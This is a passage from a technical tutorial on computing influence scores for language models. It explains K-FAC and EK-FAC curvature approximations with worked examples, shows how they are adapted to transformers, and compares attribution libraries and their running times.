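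They estimated those eigenvalues with the Lanczos method, which uses a series of Hessian-vector products to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. For OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters, they ran ten steps and found very large negative eigenvalues. They call the result only indicative because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. It is still a reason to avoid using H in a solver that requires positive curvature. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 30 times as much data hardly changed the estimated eigenvalues. A modest sample may therefore be enough to estimate the steep directions, though this does not show that it is enough for the flat ones.

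In *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to compute inverse products for models that process both images and text. They used only about 600 million of the parameters, but the full matrix for these would still take up 1.4 exabytes. Conjugate gradients on H repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early. The largest score rose from 0.19 after 10 iterations to 0.35 after 40 and 3.31 after 160, and none of the top ten training examples after 10 iterations were in the top ten after 160. Switching to G removed the negative curvature, but the residuals did not fall reliably even with substantial damping.

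This may be consistent with Klochkov and Liu's finding that LiSSA can run on seven-billion-parameter models using four GPUs. With λ = 5, the largest eigenvalue of Llama 1's damped matrix is only about 320 times the smallest, so the system is fairly easy to solve. Klochkov and Liu recommend LiSSA mainly as a baseline for checking faster approximations.

Yao and colleagues also tried the empirical Fisher, computed from only 32 examples. Its low rank made the inverse easy to apply, and they solved the system almost exactly. The rankings were stable, with a correlation of 0.993 between different sets of 32 examples. But the preconditioned query gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the original one, so the scores were close to plain dot products. The 32 gradients covered only a tiny part of the parameter space, and damping determined the result everywhere else. A solver can therefore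 produce stable rankings and a small residual even when the matrix contains little useful information about curvature. Yao and colleagues ultimately chose EK-FAC, whose inverse they could reuse for every query.

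## Kronecker-factored approximations: K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the curvature matrix with an approximation that takes little computation to invert, so preconditioning a query gradient takes only a few matrix multiplications per layer. The approximation introduces an error that running the method for longer does not reduce. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) removes part of that error.

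### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input vector a, which has M entries, by a P × M weight matrix W, so its output is z = Wa. To include a bias, one appends a 1 to a and a column to W.

Let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which backpropagation computes anyway. Raising the weight in row i and column j by a small amount raises the i-th output by aⱼ times that amount, so the derivative of the loss with respect to this weight is sᵢaⱼ. The gradient of the whole weight matrix is therefore the outer product

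D = saᵀ.

For example, if a = (1, 2) and s = (3, −1), the gradient is [[3, 6], [−1, −2]]. K-FAC uses the fact that these two vectors determine a layer's gradient on one example. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, but the two vectors have only 20,480 entries in total.

### The Kronecker product

The Kronecker product A ⊗ S replaces every entry of A with that entry times the whole matrix S. Take A = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and S = [[3, 0], [0, 1]]. Then A ⊗ S consists of the four blocks 2S, S, S and S, which gives

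[[6, 0, 3, 0], [0, 2, 0, 1], [3, 0, 3, 0], [0, 1, 0, 1]].

The same rule works for vectors. With a = (1, 2) and s = (3, −1), a ⊗ s is s followed by 2s, or (3, −1, 6, −2). Here s and 2s are the columns of the layer's gradient matrix, so a ⊗ s is that gradient written as a vector.

The Fisher matrix F, which equals G for a classifier, is the average outer product of such gradients with labels sampled from the model. The outer product of a ⊗ s with itself is aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ, so the part of G that belongs to one layer is

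G_layer = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ssᵀ].

This formula is exact. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the empirical Fisher has the same form and differs only in the vectors backpropagated to obtain s. Each example contributes a Kronecker product of two small matrices. A sum of Kronecker products is generally not itself a Kronecker product, so storing the average exactly would still require the full block.

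### The two assumptions

K-FAC first assumes no curvature between layers, so it keeps each layer's block of G and sets all other entries to zero. The inverse then splits into one inverse per layer, and the influence score becomes a sum of per-layer scores.

The network with two weights and output w₁w₂ shows the effect of dropping the entries between layers. At (0.5, 0.5), every entry of G is 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the full matrix changes w₁ and w₂ by 0.625 each per unit of extra weight on the example. Without the entries between layers, each changes by 0.375/(0.25 + 0.1) ≈ 1.07. Each layer's block treats the other layer's weight as fixed, so each weight moves far enough to correct most of the output error alone, and together they overcorrect.

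According to Hong and colleagues, the discarded entries measure how similarly changes to two layers affect the model's outputs. They cite a theoretical result that these entries become small relative to the layers' own blocks as the number of classes grows, so the approximation might be more accurate for language models with large vocabularies. But the result covers only randomly initialised networks with at most one hidden layer.

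Martens and Grosse defend the assumption by looking at the inverse of F, which is what an influence score uses. F is the covariance matrix of the gradient when the labels come from the model. In the inverse of a covariance matrix, an entry is zero if one variable does not help to predict the other once all the remaining variables are known. Derivatives for weights in the same layer should predict each other best, followed by those in neighbouring layers. In a small digit classifier with 20 units in each hidden layer, the inverse of their approximation to F was concentrated in the blocks for single layers and neighbouring pairs, although the approximation itself was not. Their evidence comes from this one network, and they added damping before inverting, which itself makes an inverse more nearly diagonal. To account for the links between neighbouring layers, they also developed a version of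 K-FAC that keeps them. It approximates the inverse more closely but requires a more complicated calculation, and EK-FAC builds on the simpler version.

K-FAC's other assumption is that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of its output-side gradients. The average of the Kronecker products then equals the Kronecker product of the averages:

G_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = E[aaᵀ] and S = E[ssᵀ].

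A has M rows and columns, and S has P.

### Inverting the small matrices

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, and we do not have to write out this large matrix either. Let V be the layer's part of the query gradient as a P × M matrix, and let v be the vector of its stacked columns. In matrix form,

(A ⊗ S)⁻¹v becomes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

In the example above, A⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]] and S⁻¹ = [[1/3, 0], [0, 1]]. Preconditioning the gradient [[3, 6], [−1, −2]] gives [[−1, 3], [1, −3]]. To check this, we can stack the columns of the result into (−1, 1, 3, −3) and multiply by the 4 × 4 matrix. This gives (3, −1, 6, −2), which is the original gradient with its columns stacked.

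The order of the two matrices in the Kronecker product depends on how a matrix is flattened into a vector. Dangel and colleagues point out that papers usually stack columns, which gives A ⊗ S, while libraries such as PyTorch store matrices row by row, which gives S ⊗ A. Both products have the same size, so code that confuses them may run without an error and return wrong influence scores.

The formula also shows what K-FAC compares. If the query's gradient in this layer is s_q a_qᵀ and the training example's is saᵀ, the undamped score is

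(a_qᵀA⁻¹a)(s_qᵀS⁻¹s).

A training example gets a large score from a layer only if both its input and its output-side gradient resemble those of the query. The plain dot product, (a_qᵀa)(s_qᵀs), has the same structure, but K-FAC gives less weight to similarities along directions that are strong throughout the training data.

### Storage and time for one layer

The savings are enormous for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

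| Matrix | Entries | Storage at four bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|
| Weights W | 67 million | 0.27 GB |
| Full block of G | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 18 million GB |
| A | 17 million | 0.07 GB |
| S | 268 million | 1.1 GB |

Inverting the full block would take roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, or almost ten years at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Inverting A and S takes about M³ + P³ = 4.5 × 10¹² operations, or in principle less than a hundredth of a second at the same speed. Grosse and colleagues consider this computation negligible for attribution, where one inversion is reused for every query.

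Multiplying a query gradient by both inverses takes M²P + MP² operations, about 1.4 × 10¹² here. Running B inputs through the layer takes about MPB operations, so preconditioning one gradient takes about as many operations as running M + P = 20,480 inputs (or tokens, in a language model) through the layer.

K-FAC can also produce a higher-rank estimate from a small sample than an ordinary average of gradient outer products. With 32 examples that each contribute one gradient, as in Yao and colleagues' test of the empirical Fisher, the ordinary average has rank at most 32. The same examples can give A and S a rank of 32 each, giving their Kronecker product rank 32 × 32 = 1,024. With enough examples to give both matrices full rank, the product covers all 67 million directions. This extra coverage is only as reliable as the independence assumption it depends on.

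### When independence fails

For a single weight, a and s are numbers, and the exact curvature is the average of a²s². If (a, s) is (2, 2) half the time and (0, 0) otherwise, the exact curvature is 16/2 = 8. The averages of a² and s² are both 2, so K-FAC's estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true value.

Now suppose that (a, s) is (2, 0) half the time and (0, 2) otherwise. The weight's gradient is always zero, so its true curvature is zero, but K-FAC still gives 4 because it uses only the separate averages, which are the same in both cases. Hong and colleagues give a similar example from real networks, where certain input patterns produce both strong activations and large error signals.

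Such an error only changes the scale of the scores when there is one weight, but it can change their order when there are several. Consider a layer with two inputs and one output. Half of the training examples have a = (2, 0) and s = ±2, and the other half have a = (0, 1) and s = ±1, where the sign depends on the sampled label. A then has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and S is the single number 2.5. The query gradient is (1, 1), and training examples X and Y have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 1).

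| Method | Curvature, first weight | Curvature, second weight | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| K-FAC | 5 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Exact block | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

K-FAC only partly corrects the scores. It gives X and Y equal influence, when Y should have four times the influence of X. Since S is a single number here, the exact block is itself a Kronecker product, but K-FAC does not recover it because it averages the two factors separately.

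Martens and Grosse call replacing the average of products with the product of averages a major approximation, and they do not expect it to become exact under realistic conditions. Because the labels come from the model, s averages to zero for every input, so a and s are uncorrelated. If they were also jointly Gaussian, they would be independent and K-FAC's block would be exact. The error therefore depends on higher-order cumulants, which measure forms of dependence that a Gaussian distribution does not have. In their digit classifier, the total error over four layers was 2,894, compared with an upper bound of 4,135 calculated from the cumulants. This supports their account of where the error comes from, but we would need the size of F's own entries to tell whether the error is small.

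### Cases that are useful for testing code

K-FAC's approximation of a layer's curvature is exact if either the layer's input or the set of vectors backpropagated to its output is the same for every example. Dangel and colleagues use two such cases as software tests.

A dataset with one example is the simpler case because there is nothing to average. Each layer's A ⊗ S should then equal the exact block, whatever the activation functions. If it does not, the code may be backpropagating the wrong vectors.

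The other case is a network made only of linear layers and trained with squared error. The derivative of its outputs with respect to z is the same for every input, and the second derivative of the loss is constant, so S does not depend on the example. Because this test uses several examples, it can reveal a missing or repeated division by the number of examples, which a test on a single example would miss. This error matters for attribution even if it scales all layers equally, because it changes the size of the curvature relative to λ.

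K-FAC does not match the empirical Fisher in the linear network, because the empirical Fisher uses the dataset's labels, so s contains the prediction error, which differs between examples. Passing both tests shows that a program computes K-FAC correctly, but not that K-FAC is accurate for the network under study.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

EK-FAC starts from the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S. If x is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α, and y is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue β, then x ⊗ y is an eigenvector of A ⊗ S with eigenvalue αβ. Preconditioning with K-FAC therefore means writing the gradient in terms of these eigenvectors, dividing each component by its eigenvalue αβ, and changing back to the original parameters.

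The directions may be reasonable even when the eigenvalues are not. In the layer above, K-FAC's 67 million eigenvalues are all products of 4,096 values of α and 16,384 values of β, which leaves little freedom to match the true curvatures. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep the eigenvectors and measure the curvature along each one directly. The curvature along x ⊗ y is the average squared component of the gradient in that direction,

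E[(yᵀDx)²],

where D is the layer's gradient as a matrix.

In the example with X and Y, the eigenvectors of A point along the two weights. The squared gradient for the first weight is 16 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its corrected eigenvalue is 8. For the second weight, it is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the corrected eigenvalue is 0.5. These eigenvalues match those of the exact block, and the scores become 0.5 for X and 2 for Y.

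George and colleagues prove that EK-FAC's eigenvalues bring the approximation as close to G_layer as possible for fixed eigenvectors. They measure closeness by the Frobenius norm of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors, the approximation is diagonal. EK-FAC sets its diagonal entries equal to those of G_layer, and the choice of eigenvalues doesn't affect the error off the diagonal. K-FAC's products αβ are one possible choice of eigenvalues, so EK-FAC is always at least as accurate as K-FAC by this measure.

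However, a closer matrix does not guarantee a closer inverse, as George and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the exact block, written in these coordinates, is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. EK-FAC keeps only the diagonal entries, 1 and 1, and suppose K-FAC replaces them with 0.5 and 0.4. The exact inverse turns the gradient (1, −1) into (10, −10), EK-FAC leaves it at (1, −1), and K-FAC gives (2, −2.5). K-FAC's result is slightly closer to the exact one for this gradient, although its matrix is further from the exact block. This can happen because the Frobenius norm mostly reflects large entries, while the inverse depends heavily on directions of low curvature. The proof is a good reason to prefer EK-FAC, but only experiments can show whether it improves influence scores.

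George and colleagues developed EK-FAC to speed up training. It lets an optimiser update the eigenvalues at every step and the eigenvectors only occasionally. Their comparison of gradient correlations in a small network trained on handwritten digits is more relevant to attribution. For a block of 250 parameters, the gradient's components were far less correlated along K-FAC's eigenvectors than along the original parameters. This supports ignoring the off-diagonal entries in the eigenvector coordinates, at least for that block.

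### The EK-FAC algorithm

Damping is another reason to work with eigenvectors. A ⊗ S + λI is generally not a Kronecker product, so the formula S⁻¹VA⁻¹ no longer applies. Optimisers often damp A and S separately, which keeps the formula but produces a different matrix from A ⊗ S + λI. In the eigenvector basis, one can add λ to each eigenvalue instead.

The full calculation has seven steps, of which only the last two depend on the query.

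1. Run the network on a sample of training inputs and record the input a of each layer.
2. For each of these inputs, sample a label from the model's predictions, backpropagate the loss for that label, and record s at each layer.
3. Average aaᵀ and ssᵀ over the sample to get A and S for each layer.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, and store them as the columns of Q_A and Q_S.
5. Go through the data again, with sampled labels. For each layer gradient D, compute Q_SᵀDQ_A and square every entry. Average the squares to get Λ, a P × M table of corrected eigenvalues.
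6. For each query, write its gradient in the layer as a matrix V and compute

   Q_S [(Q_SᵀVQ_A) / (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ,

   adding λ to every entry of Λ and dividing entry by entry.
7. Take the dot product of the result with each training gradient, and add up the layers.

In the example with X and Y, adding λ = 0.1 raises the divisors from 8 and 0.5 to 8.1 and 0.6, so the scores become 0.49 and 1.67.

When D is a single outer product saᵀ, step 5 takes little computation, because Q_SᵀDQ_A is the outer product of Q_Sᵀs and Q_Aᵀa. In a language model, D is a sum of such products over the tokens of a passage, and the products must be summed before squaring.

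The formula in step 6 needs four matrix multiplications, two to change coordinates and two to change back. This is about twice as much computation as K-FAC's formula, but it grows at the same rate with layer size. Computing the eigenvectors takes longer than applying them. Wang and colleagues estimate that, for a fixed number of equally wide layers, this computation grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.5, and the storage grows in proportion to that number. A model with 100 times as many parameters would thus need about 1,000 times the computation and 100 times the storage. With an eigendecomposition of the full curvature matrix, the same increase in parameters would require a million times the computation and 10,000 times the storage.

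Some published formulas have Q_SVQ_Aᵀ where step 6 has Q_SᵀVQ_A. They are correct if the eigenvectors are the rows of Q_A and Q_S, but most software returns eigenvectors as columns. A quick test is to compute Q_SᵀSQ_S, which should be diagonal if the eigenvectors are columns.

### How much memory EK-FAC needs

EK-FAC stores Q_A, Q_S and Λ, which have M², P² and MP entries. Dividing by the layer's MP weights gives a memory overhead of

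M/P + P/M + 1.

For 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, this is 0.25 + 4 + 1 = 5.25. The layer's 67 million weights take up 0.27 GB, and EK-FAC needs another 1.4 GB. A model with a billion parameters in layers of this shape would need about 21 GB on top of its weights.

The overhead depends only on the ratio between inputs and outputs. A layer that goes from 16,384 inputs back to 4,096 outputs also has an overhead of 5.25. The minimum is 3, when the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal, and the overhead is much higher for very uneven layers. If a language model's final layer turned 4,096 inputs into scores for 100,000 possible tokens, S alone would have 10 billion entries, and the overhead would be about 25. This is one reason to leave some layers out of the calculation or to divide S into smaller blocks, although either choice adds error.

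### Errors that the correction leaves

EK-FAC changes the eigenvalues of A ⊗ S but keeps its eigenvectors, so it rescales the coordinates without rotating them (Hong et al.). If the true eigenvectors point in other directions, the correction may have no effect.

The layer in this example again has two inputs and one output. Half of the training examples have a = (2, 1) and an average s² of 3, and the other half have a = (2, −1) and an average s² of 1. The products of the two inputs cancel, so A is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and S is 2. K-FAC therefore gives curvatures of 8 and 2. EK-FAC measures the curvature along the same two directions and gets the same values. But the exact block is [[8, 2], [2, 2]]. Its off-diagonal entries are not zero because they weight the products of the inputs by s², which is larger on average for the examples with a = (2, 1), so the products no longer cancel.

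Suppose the query gradient is (6, 1), and two training examples have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1).

| Curvature matrix | Score of the example with gradient (2, 1) | Score of the example with gradient (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| K-FAC or EK-FAC | 2 | 1 |
| Exact block | 1.33 | 2 |

EK-FAC reverses the ranking even though both of its eigenvalues are correct for its eigenvectors. Fitting it to more data would not help, because the example already uses exact averages.

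The correction also works within each layer, so it cannot restore the links between layers. In the network with two weights, K-FAC and EK-FAC both give each weight a curvature of 0.25, and both overestimate the parameter change. This error can grow with depth. If a network's output is the product of k weights that all equal 1, every entry of G is 1, and G has an eigenvalue of k in the direction that raises all the weights together. The layers' separate blocks give a curvature of 1 in that direction, so without damping the estimated movement is k times too large. In a real network, the factor depends on how far an example's gradients in different layers push the outputs the same way, so some examples' scores are inflated more than others, which can change the ranking.

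Reducing these errors requires information about G that A, S and Λ do not contain. ASTRA, an iterative solver by Wang and colleagues, gets this information from products of G with vectors and uses EK-FAC's approximate inverse to speed up its iterations.

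## Computing EK-FAC influence scores for a language model

Once the EK-FAC matrices have been computed, preconditioning a query gradient is quick. Most of the computation goes into the gradients of the training texts, of which there may be millions. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues developed a procedure for both steps and ran it on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most about 300 million parameters.

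### The procedure and what it costs

A query to a language model consists of a prompt and a completion, and the measurement is the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. Each training example is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), 512 tokens long in the 2023 runs.

| Step | What one computes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the factors | The averages A and S for each layer, from a sample of training text | Once per model |
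| Decompose them | The eigenvectors of A and S | Once per model |
| Fit the eigenvalues | The average squared gradient along each eigenvector, in a second pass over the sample | Once per model |
| Precondition | (G + λI)⁻¹q for the query gradient q | Once per query |
| Score | The gradient g of each candidate sequence, and its dot product with the preconditioned query gradient | Once per training sequence if queries share the gradients, otherwise once per sequence and query |

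Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, timed these steps on a tiny transformer with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers they scored. The three one-time steps took 1.17 hours on one GPU. Scoring 500 candidate sequences for a query then took 3.6 seconds, compared with 914 seconds using the conjugate gradient method, which requires no set-up. EK-FAC was therefore faster overall from the fifth query onwards.

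### Adapting EK-FAC to a transformer

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. Grosse and colleagues scored only the MLP weights and treated all other weights as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, and earlier research had located factual knowledge in them, but scoring only these layers misses any influence that passes through the attention weights. In the tiny transformer, attention weights made up 25% of the scored parameters and contributed 14.5% of the influence. When Bao and colleagues left them out, the rank correlation with the conjugate-gradient scores fell from 0.61 to 0.52. The drop could be larger or smaller in a model thousands of times the size.

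The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its tokens, although training code often reports the average. The Fisher matrix F equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G only for the sum. To estimate F, one feeds in the real text and samples a label from the model's predictions at every position. The sampled tokens never replace the input, so the label at one position may not match the input at the next. This is the correct procedure for approximating G.

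A further complication is that a transformer applies the same weight matrix at every position. With input aₜ and output-side gradient sₜ at position t, a layer's gradient on a sequence of T tokens is the sum

D = Σₜ sₜaₜᵀ.

K-FAC's derivation assumed that each example's gradient for a weight matrix is a single outer product, but for a sequence of T tokens it is a sum of T outer products, one per token. The curvature along a direction is T times that of one token if the tokens' contributions are uncorrelated and T² times if they are identical, which is a 512-fold difference for 512 tokens. The labels at different positions are sampled independently, so any correlation arises because attention lets a change at one position affect the predictions at later ones.

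Grosse and colleagues expect the amount of correlation between tokens to vary by direction, so rescaling the whole matrix by one factor would not correct for it. Directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, while directions related to the topic of a text may be correlated over long distances. Suppose one direction of each kind has a per-token curvature of 1. Over 512 tokens, the grammar direction has a curvature of 512 and the topic direction up to 262,144. A method that treats tokens as independent would give both 512, so it would greatly overstate the influence of texts that share the query's topic.

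They solved this by fitting A and S as if the tokens were independent, keeping only the eigenvectors, and then measuring the eigenvalues with gradients summed over the whole sequence. In the example, this would give the correct eigenvalues, 512 and 262,144, if the eigenvectors point along the two directions. If correlations between tokens link different eigenvectors, the method ignores those links.

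For the largest models, Grosse and colleagues also divided the curvature matrix within each layer into blocks to save memory. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, EK-FAC normally stores 5.25 numbers per weight, 4 of them for the eigenvectors of S. Splitting the outputs into four equal groups would reduce that 4 to 1 and the total to 2.25, but the approximation would then omit any curvature linking outputs in different groups.

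### Why training gradients become the bottleneck

For the same layer, preconditioning one query gradient takes about 2.7 × 10¹² operations, and computing the gradient for one 512-token sequence takes about 10¹¹. Preconditioning therefore takes about as much computation as 27 training gradients, while a search may need millions of them. Scoring an entire pretraining corpus would take about as much computation as pretraining, which Grosse and colleagues put at millions of dollars, and searching separately for each query would repeat that computation.

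One way to reduce the number of gradients is to filter the corpus by keywords. Grosse and colleagues used a version of TF-IDF, a standard technique in text search, which adds up a weight for each of the query's tokens that occurs in a document. If n of the C documents in the corpus contain the token, its weight is

log((C − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5) + 1).

In a corpus of a million documents, a token that occurs in 900,000 of them has a weight of 0.1, and one that occurs in only 100 has a weight of 9.2. Gradients were computed only for the 10,000 sequences with the highest total weights.

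The filter biases the results. Two queries may have different influential sequences because influence really differs or just because they match different keywords. The filter also removes texts that are related to the query in meaning but share few words with it, which are the most interesting texts for studying how a model generalises. Bao and colleagues filtered by meaning instead, choosing the documents whose embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) were closest to the query's. This finds paraphrases that a keyword filter would miss, but it still limits in advance what kind of text can count as influential.

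Query batching makes the filter unnecessary. A training gradient does not depend on the query, so one can compute it once and take its dot product with many preconditioned query gradients. Holding those query gradients takes a lot of memory, since each is as large as the scored part of the model. Saving the training gradients to disk would not help, because Grosse and colleagues found that loading them took longer than recomputing them.

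They therefore compressed each layer's preconditioned query gradient into a rank-32 matrix, which is a sum of 32 outer products. Before preconditioning, a layer's query gradient compresses well because its rank is at most the number of tokens in the query. EK-FAC can raise the rank because it divides each entry in the eigenvector coordinates by a different number. Even so, rank-32 compression made a negligible difference to the scores in tests on the 52-billion-parameter model.

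For the layer above, 32 outer products take 32 × (4,096 + 16,384) = 655,360 numbers, compared with 67 million for the full gradient, so about a hundred compressed queries fit in the space of one. The dot product is also quick. If the compressed query gradient is Σₖ uₖvₖᵀ, its dot product with the training gradient is

Σₖ Σₜ (uₖᵀsₜ)(vₖᵀaₜ),

which takes about 0.3% as many operations as computing the training gradient.

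Batching does not necessarily use less computation than filtering. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, a thousand times as many as the filter kept for each query, so about a thousand queries would have to share the scan for it to use as little computation per query as the filter. The scan's advantage is that it avoids the filter's keyword bias. To decide how far to scan, they fitted a power law to the highest scores from a smaller scan. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million sequences would find ten that scored at least as high as the filter's top ten. Even 10 million sequences were a fraction of the pretraining corpus, so the scan probably missed some with higher scores.

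To study a general behaviour, one can also combine many queries into one measurement. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the log-probability of declining to answer over 300 unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A combined measurement has a single gradient, so it needs only one preconditioning step and one set of dot products, but it cannot show which training examples matter for which question.

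### Splitting a score by layer and token

EK-FAC ignores curvature between layers, so each layer contributes separately to the score. Within a layer, the training gradient is a sum over tokens. If R is the layer's part of the preconditioned query gradient, written as a matrix, the token at position t contributes

sₜᵀRaₜ,

and adding these numbers over all tokens and layers gives the score of the sequence. The split needs no extra gradients, because backpropagation already produces aₜ and sₜ.

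On average, Grosse and colleagues found influence spread about evenly over the layers. Influence in the lowest and highest layers followed the wording more closely, while influence in the middle layers reflected more abstract similarities. Computing scores for the last layer alone, a common shortcut, would therefore miss the more abstract influence in the middle layers. The split by layer is only as reliable as the assumption that G is block-diagonal, with one block per layer, because the exact inverse of G contains terms that involve two layers.

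Token scores are harder to interpret. The input aₜ contains information from earlier tokens, and sₜ depends on the losses at later ones, so a token's contribution is not the effect of deleting it. If attention gathers the content of a sentence at its full stop, the full stop may get the highest score. The scores also appear one position early. When a text is influential because it contains "President George Washington", the highlighted word is often "President", where the model predicts "George". Grosse and colleagues could learn little from the sign of an individual token's score. They also describe a more direct alternative, which estimates the effect of erasing a token either by removing its loss or by setting its input vector to zero.

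Token scores are still useful for locating the relevant part of a long text. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pythia-410M, a small language model. The query was a statement that the plain maskray, a stingray, feeds on caridean, with "shrimp" as the next word. In a training paragraph about the same fish, the gradient dot product gave the largest token scores to fragments such as the end of "hunts", whereas EK-FAC gave them to "of caridean", just before "shrimp". This is only one example, and the EK-FAC factors were fitted on only 32 paragraphs.

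Grosse and colleagues also used token scores to flag suspicious results, because sequences whose influence came from very few tokens often seemed unrelated to the query. They divided the L2 norm of the token scores by the sum of their absolute values and marked a sequence as spurious if the ratio exceeded 2/3. The ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence, 0.71 if two tokens share it equally and 0.58 if three do. Grosse and colleagues do not know whether the marked sequences reflect errors in the method or real influence, so anyone who applies this rule should keep a list of the sequences it removes.

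### Tracing a fine-tuned model to its pretraining data

The 2023 scores apply only to the pretrained model, but most people use models that developers have fine-tuned, for example to follow instructions. The scores can help explain why the pretrained model could produce a response, but not why the fine-tuned model produces that response rather than another.

Bao and colleagues extend the score to both stages. They treat fine-tuning as minimising the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖² on distance from the pretrained parameters θ_pt. At the fine-tuned parameters θ_ft, the gradient of this objective is zero:

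∇L_ft(θ_ft) + α(θ_ft − θ_pt) = 0.

Now give a pretraining example extra weight ε. Differentiating with respect to ε gives

(H_ft + αI) · dθ_ft/dε = α · dθ_pt/dε.

The ordinary influence formula gives dθ_pt/dε = −H_pt⁻¹g. Substituting this, replacing both Hessians with damped Gauss-Newton matrices and dropping the constant α leaves the score

qᵀ(G_ft + λ_ftI)⁻¹(G_pt + λ_ptI)⁻¹g,

where q comes from the fine-tuned model and g from the pretrained one.

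The additional inverse accounts for fine-tuning partly overwriting changes in the pretrained parameters. Along a direction in which the fine-tuning loss has curvature σ, a fraction α/(σ + α) of any such change remains after fine-tuning. With α = 0.1, the whole change remains where σ = 0, and 1% remains where σ = 9.9.

The method needs a separate set of EK-FAC matrices for each of the two stages. It works even when fine-tuning replaces the model's output layer, which makes it impossible to compute the pretraining loss on the fine-tuned model. Its main weakness is that it assumes a penalty that was not part of the actual fine-tuning. To support this assumption, Bao and colleagues show that fine-tuning moved the weight vectors of two models by no more than 8% of their length. This makes a penalty plausible but does not show that fine-tuning behaved as if there were one.

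The scores were tested on BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, by checking whether sentences that state a fact ranked highly for questions about it. With damping of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁸, the two-stage score retrieved these sentences better than the ordinary score or keyword search. With damping of 10⁻⁴, both influence scores did little better than the gradient dot product. The test measures retrieval, and a sentence can state a fact without being the reason the model learned it.

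In a case study, the 3-billion-parameter model dolly-v2-3b answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score says that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and describes a similar cookie from Kyoto. A high score for a relevant article therefore does not show that the model's answer is correct.

### Software and running times

The Kronfluence library, released in July 2024, provides an official implementation of the 2023 method. Researchers were using a second library, Bergson, by 2025, and a third, dattri-LLM, followed in 2026. Liu and colleagues, who develop dattri-LLM, compared the three on Pythia-410M, using one A40 GPU and 1,024 training sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives the times in seconds without gradient compression.

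| Library | Dot product, 1 query | EK-FAC, 1 query | EK-FAC, 16 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kronfluence | 50 | 347 | 360 |
| Bergson | 53 | 278 | 461 |
| dattri-LLM | 45 | 223 | 230 |

With one query, EK-FAC took five to seven times as long as the dot product, but most of the extra time went to fitting the matrices. At dattri-LLM's speed, dot products with a million sequences would take about 12 hours, and the same fit would add only three minutes. In Kronfluence and dattri-LLM, 15 more queries added less than 15 seconds.

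Larger models need far more time and memory. On one B200 GPU, dattri-LLM scored 64 queries against 512 short sequences in 17 seconds for GPT-2 (124 million parameters), 447 seconds for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57 minutes for OLMo-3-7B. Bergson took 171 seconds for GPT-2 and 76 minutes for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it ran out of memory on OLMo-3-7B.

Reports differ on the largest model that EK-FAC can handle. According to *Bergson*, both Bergson and Kronfluence can run it on a 14-billion-parameter model using eight A100 GPUs. In Liu and colleagues' tests on four H200 GPUs, the largest models that ran had 7 billion parameters with Bergson and 3 billion with Kronfluence. The hardware and settings differed, so a trial run is a better guide than either figure. Liu and colleagues also ran EK-FAC in dattri-LLM on a 110-billion-parameter model, but only after using random projections to shrink each layer's inputs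 and output-side gradients to 64 numbers per token.

The libraries also differ in how they handle training gradients. Bergson can store them on disk, usually in compressed form, for later queries. It can also score sequences as it reads them and save only the scores, which avoids compression but requires knowing the queries in advance. For each layer, dattri-LLM either forms the gradient matrix or keeps the vectors aₜ and sₜ. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the vectors take less space for sequences of up to about 3,300 tokens.

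Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts. *Bergson* notes that neither Bergson nor Kronfluence tracks the experts in newer implementations that store them as one combined parameter. The experts usually hold most of the model's weights, so it is important to check which layers a run included.

### Common mistakes

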